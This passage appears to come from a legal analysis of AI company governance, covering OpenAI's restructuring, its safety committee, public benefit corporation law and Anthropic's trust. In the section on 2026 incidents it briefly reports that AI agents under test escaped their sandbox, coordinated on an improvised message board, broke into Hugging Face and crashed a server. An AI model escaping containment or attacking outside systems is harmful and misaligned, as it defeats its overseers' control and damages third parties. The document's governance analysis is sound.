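The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more than Musk, and without a trial. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder with no control over the business. After both offices pressed it, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In October the two offices agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for a set of commitments. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement, while Delaware issued a statement with similar conditions. The most important commitments on safety are:

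- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require precautions. It can even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
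- The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

The committee's chair is in effect a board observer at the PBC. Packin and Alon-Beck study observers mainly as a way for investors to monitor a company, but here a charity uses one to monitor its own subsidiary.

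The commitments only partly meet the campaigners' main objection of May 2025. Directors must put the mission first on safety and security, but on other matters they may still balance it against profit. OpenAI has not publicly explained which matters count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee has very wide power if it decides this itself, but if the company's managers decide, they could keep difficult questions away from it.

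Enforcement still depends mostly on the attorneys general. California's memorandum is between the state's attorney general and the nonprofit only, and they must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Donors and the public have no role in enforcing it. The two parties can also end it by written consent, so its value depends partly on who is attorney general. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that both states can now sue OpenAI for breaking explicit terms, and that large shareholders may also have a claim under the PBC's charter. Proving that OpenAI broke an explicit term should be easier than proving that it failed to benefit humanity.

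### The committee and the safety incidents of 2026

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports this testimony, found no details of when or why the committee acted. A delay is milder than a refusal, but it can be expensive in a competitive market, so the committee appears to have some real authority.

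The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious incident is unknown. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warning signs since May, when the agents were already exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about these events, but it said the committee would oversee the investigation.

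The committee's clearest power, halting a release, was no help here because the models caused the damage before release. Its general authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have stepped in earlier if it had known what was happening. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff ten months later. The Foundation could ask for staff, because the memorandum requires the PBC to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation may never ask for the staff if its other directors share that view.

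In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and testing because its next model, Astra, was approaching a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain attributes the pause to OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and mentions no order from the committee or the Foundation's board. The pause is evidence that OpenAI can restrain itself, but not that the nonprofit made it do so.

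The campaigners rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of noncompliance. It shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but the rule is about directors' reasons, and directors who were careless but did not consider profit would not have broken it. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need to learn what the directors knew and considered. California's attorney general can ask about this in regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff and the Foundation's directors, but outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI publishes. The PBC must report each year on its progress toward the mission, though the Grunin Center points out that the agreements do not specify what it should measure.

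### Enforcing safety without the mission

A state can also regulate safety directly. Under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain objects that this framework is weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models in use outside the company, so it may not cover agents that escape during internal tests.

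States can also sue over harm to the public. Not For Private Gain notes that Florida's attorney general and others have sued OpenAI, alleging that its protections for minors are inadequate. Such a claim need not depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose, so a state could bring one against a developer with no nonprofit parent. If a state sued over the Hugging Face attack, it could argue, as the campaigners do, that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It would not have to prove that directors put profit first or establish what benefiting humanity requires. But such a suit usually comes after the harm, while the committee can hold back a model before it causes any.

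## Public benefit corporations and other ways to combine mission and profit

Two state attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its mission because it began as a charity. For a startup without a charity, the closest legal substitute is the public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware adopted this corporate form in 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic both formed their PBCs there.

### What Delaware requires

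The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit, but sets no weights for them. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could give profit a weight of a third, or only 20%. By the same reasoning, they could give it 90%.

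A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the charter excludes damages, as OpenAI's does, directors who fail that test owe none unless they had a conflict of interest.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance between mission and profit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, it was worth about $500 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. A stock market listing would lower its threshold to $2 million, which is already the threshold at Anthropic. But stockholders can also use this right to sue directors for neglecting profit.

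The people a mission is supposed to help cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. They also may not learn how well the company is serving that mission. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

Weiss notes that there are no reported Delaware suits to enforce a PBC's social mission. The lack of suits doesn't show that PBCs keep their promises, because startup investors seldom sue founders over anything. Investors known for suing founders would lose future deals.

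| | Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | Delaware PBC with no special charter terms |
|---|---|---|
| First duty | The mission, ahead of investors | A balance of three interests, in no set order |
| Limit on returns | A fixed multiple of the investment, with the rest going to the nonprofit | None |
| Who picks directors | The nonprofit's board, which ran the company and chose its own successors | Stockholders |
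| Who can sue over the mission | Attorneys general and the nonprofit's own directors | Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold |

### Capped returns in a PBC

Alon-Beck and Oranburg call the PBC a "potential" blueprint for companies like OpenAI, but they write in the Bloomberg Law article that PBC law "doesn't contemplate capped returns on investment". They want lawmakers to adapt PBC principles to AI and other high-stakes industries, or write a separate law for hybrid entities. They don't say what terms such a law, or a standard capped-profit form, should contain.

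Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) provisions never mention capped returns, but they make a PBC subject to the rest of the state's corporation law, which lets a company issue classes of stock with different rights. A PBC's charter could create investor shares that collect dividends and sale proceeds only until the total reaches, say, 20 times the original price. A second class, held by a nonprofit, would collect everything after that. The cap would stay with the share if the investor sold it, so a buyer would pay only for the returns left under the cap.

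Anthropic's charter already caps the return on one class of stock at zero. The trust that elects most of the company's directors holds this stock, which, Fried and Reiter report, receives no dividends and no payment if the company is wound up. This shows that a PBC can limit what a class of shares earns, but it is weak evidence about whether investors would accept a cap, because the trust isn't an investor.

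Companies can therefore cap returns without a new law, though one could still be useful. With a standard form, each company wouldn't have to draft its own terms and investors wouldn't have to decipher them, and Weiss counts this kind of difficulty among the drawbacks of unusual structures. A statute could also make a cap harder to remove. A cap in a charter lasts only as long as the people who can amend the charter want to keep it, and OpenAI abandoned its caps less than seven years after adopting them.

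Setting the cap would be difficult. Weiss gives the example of a startup with an expected value of $100 million and two equal owners. Its managers propose a safety feature that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. On average the company gains $5 million, so an owner without a cap gains $2.5 million and supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gets $50 million in the good case and $45 million in the bad one. That owner loses $2.5 million on average, so they have a financial reason to object.

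The second owner would behave just like the first if the cap were $500 million, but wouldn't care if it were $5 million, because the payout would be the same either way. The cap does the most damage when it is close to what the owner expects to receive, and that amount changes as the company grows. A law that fixed one multiple for every company would set some companies' caps close to that amount. Weiss's example assumes that both owners can veto safety decisions. OpenAI's capped investors could not, although they could refuse to fund the next round.

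### Whether PBC duties strengthen a mission

Becoming a PBC slightly strengthens an ordinary company's mission. Fried and Reiter explain that directors of a conventional corporation can get away with sacrificing profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional, while directors of a PBC can make large, open and continuing sacrifices. Weiss thinks even this advantage is marginal, because a conventional corporation can give outsiders a veto over safety decisions through its charter or, since a recent change to Delaware law, by contract with a shareholder. Courts have not yet decided how much power directors can sign away under that change.

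For OpenAI, the standard PBC duties would have weakened a mission that previously came first. They also do little to restrain a company with a purpose as broad as OpenAI's. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Jens Dammann, a corporate law professor at the University of Texas, said that a company dedicated to a very broad version of the public good can defend every decision. Michael Dorff of UCLA added that a PBC's own documents matter most.

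OpenAI Group PBC's documents are more detailed than most. Its charter contains the mission-only rule for safety and security that the attorneys general obtained. It also protects directors from liability for following that rule, which the PBC form alone would not do. Fried and Reiter expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects, so the rule could cover much of the business.

### A safety committee for every AI startup

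Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI startup, without changing the company's form. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and the private sector. It is modeled on the audit committee, which listed companies are expected to have under American securities rules. The safety committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the framework.

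This proposal addresses a weakness that Weiss finds in "aligned structuring", Weiss's term for arrangements that divide control and profits so that public interests take priority. Such arrangements usually give control to outsiders with no financial stake, who have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but may also understand less. Weiss contrasts a weapon that selects its own targets with an app that makes music playlists. Anyone can see why losing control of the weapon would be a disaster, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. The app is easy to understand, but its effects on culture are hard to understand. A founder may be the better judge of the weapon, despite having money at stake. A committee of independent experts could combine the founder's knowledge with the outsider's lack of conflict.

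The body Fan and Nguyen describe would have less power than OpenAI's committee, because it would review and recommend but have no authority to stop a release. Lawfare objects that independent oversight committees have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and argues that a company also needs safety governance within its teams. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this objection, since its agents misbehaved for weeks in internal tests and there is no public evidence that anyone told the committee.

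The proposal's main advantage is that it would apply to competitors equally, so no company would lose investors by adopting it. But this depends on many states passing similar laws. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, began as a Nevada company, so a Delaware rule would not have covered it.

### What the nonprofit was owed

Alon-Beck commented twice in late 2024 on OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation. In October, she and her colleague Eric Chaffee told Business Insider that the change could give Altman more control and attract more investment. They also thought it might let investors collect returns more easily, though OpenAI would lose a nonprofit's tax benefits. Case Western Reserve University attributes these views to both professors without distinguishing who said what.

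In November Alon-Beck told Yahoo Finance that OpenAI was hard to value because it disclosed so little. According to Case Western Reserve University, she said traditional methods were less reliable for a company with such unusual assets and structure, and that people should treat any valuation as a range.

Her point about valuation matters because a charity cannot give its assets away. Dorff told Engadget that those assets must remain dedicated to the charity's purpose. The main assets of OpenAI's nonprofit were its control of the business and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. It needed fair payment for giving up either one, and underestimating their value would have moved billions of dollars from the charity to private investors.

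The right to profits above the caps was especially hard to price because it would pay nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors were entitled to the first $1 trillion of the company's value, and that the company had a 5% chance of being worth $11 trillion and would otherwise stay below $1 trillion. The nonprofit's right would be worth 5% of $10 trillion, or $500 billion, before any discount for the delay in payment. If the chance were only 2%, the right would be worth $200 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between those figures, so an honest valuer could offer only a range.

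Compensating the nonprofit for losing control was even harder. Dorff doubted that "any number" would let it do its job without that control. OpenAI was also negotiating under a deadline. Engadget reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if the company did not free itself from the nonprofit's control in less than two years.

### The October 2025 restructuring

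The final deal avoided the problem of pricing control because the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI says the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The deal removed the profit caps, and everyone now owns ordinary stock. The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

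The Foundation's power over the PBC's board comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. According to the agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025), only the Foundation's own board can decide to give these shares up. The other shareholders can also remove PBC directors if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but they may remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter doubt that this removal power matters much, since the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choice.

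Delaware's attorney general had sought fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology, according to Delaware News (2025). Whether 26% was fair depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. With the invented figures above, and ignoring the warrant, 26% is worth more to the nonprofit than the old arrangement until the company's value reaches about $1.35 trillion, and less above that. At $11 trillion, the Foundation would have $2.86 trillion, compared with $10 trillion under the caps. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual crossover point, because OpenAI announced the cap for its first investors but not the caps for later rounds. But the trade gave the charity more in ordinary outcomes and less if AGI transforms the world, the outcome for which OpenAI had designed the caps.

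The deal met some of Alon-Beck and Oranburg's concerns. The mission now has written priority on safety matters, and the charter and the agreements with the states are public, whereas OpenAI had kept the caps for later investors private. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent of management. The deal did less to create the strong and independent nonprofit board they hoped for. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, and the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the PBC's board within a year, but a month before that deadline Zico Kolter was still the only Foundation director not on it.

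The concern about biased directors also still applies, though less strongly. The directors decide how the Foundation spends its money, so a more profitable PBC gives them more to spend on causes they favour, even if they own no shares. Lawmakers did not create a new legal form for hybrids. Two attorneys general instead negotiated special terms for one company, and the best-known user of the capped-profit model gave it up.

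Alon-Beck and Chaffee were right that conventional stock would suit investors. Their prediction about Altman's control depended on the nonprofit giving up control, as OpenAI then planned, but the nonprofit kept it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic separates money from control more completely. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 the trust appointed four of the seven directors. Fried and Reiter found that a private agreement with investors listed certain decisions that could require the votes of 61% of the directors or the consent of a director elected by investors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's appointees could not always act alone.

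The trust is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation in other ways. It has no safety committee with the power to halt a release, and Anthropic's directors must balance the mission with profit but never have to put the mission first. A supermajority of stockholders, the required size of which is undisclosed, can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic's advisers call this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

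Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its seven co-founders a third centre of power. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, that the trust would still elect a majority of the board. But a single share, held through a company the co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The co-founders lose this power if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

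Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to dilute the founders, who each owned slightly less than 2%, and so make the kill switch easier for other investors to use. The founders' share may instead make it harder. Fortune reported that the trust's terms can still be amended, and if the founders' share counts in the vote to amend them, no supermajority is possible without the founders. Anthropic's mission would then depend heavily on them. They are better protected from investors than OpenAI's managers are, but no attorney general supervises them as guardians of a charity.

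### The Ben & Jerry's objection

Fried and Reiter argue that mission-minded directors may do too much, not only too little, as most critics of these structures fear. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and investors cannot replace them. Guardians may harm both investors and their own mission, because a company cannot easily reward them for pursuing an open-ended goal like benefiting humanity, and nobody can dismiss them for pursuing it badly.

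The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company's market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever went against the board's wishes and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

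Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and it ended with Altman back in charge. Most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later did too. Fortune (2026) noted that of the only three companies to have tried such guardians, one had failed spectacularly, another had already gone through a crisis, and the third, Anthropic, had just filed to go public.

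Fried and Reiter acknowledge that three companies are very few to generalise from, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The best reply is that the guardians failed in both cases because they had too little power. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, so it could go around the board. OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft would hire them. This fits Weiss's view that formal control gives people little power unless they also control the money, computing power or talent. If Weiss is right, a kill switch protects investors but weakens the guardians further.

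The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also uncertain. Fan and Nguyen report that safety concerns had already driven Dario and Daniela Amodei to leave in 2020 and found Anthropic, three years before the crisis. They attribute the May 2024 departures to researchers' belief that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to address such concerns. Some of those researchers might have left even without the dismissal.

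Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use the kill switch if humanity were really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That is plausible when the danger is obvious, but a board is most useful when the evidence is still disputed. Investors who stand to lose billions may then sincerely believe the guardians are overreacting.

Their most troubling point for OpenAI and Anthropic is that if one company's guardians abandon a dangerous but profitable project, a rival without guardians can take it up, and the public gains little. This is a reason to prefer rules for every developer over a better charter for one. An example would be Fan and Nguyen's committee, if it were also given the power to halt releases.
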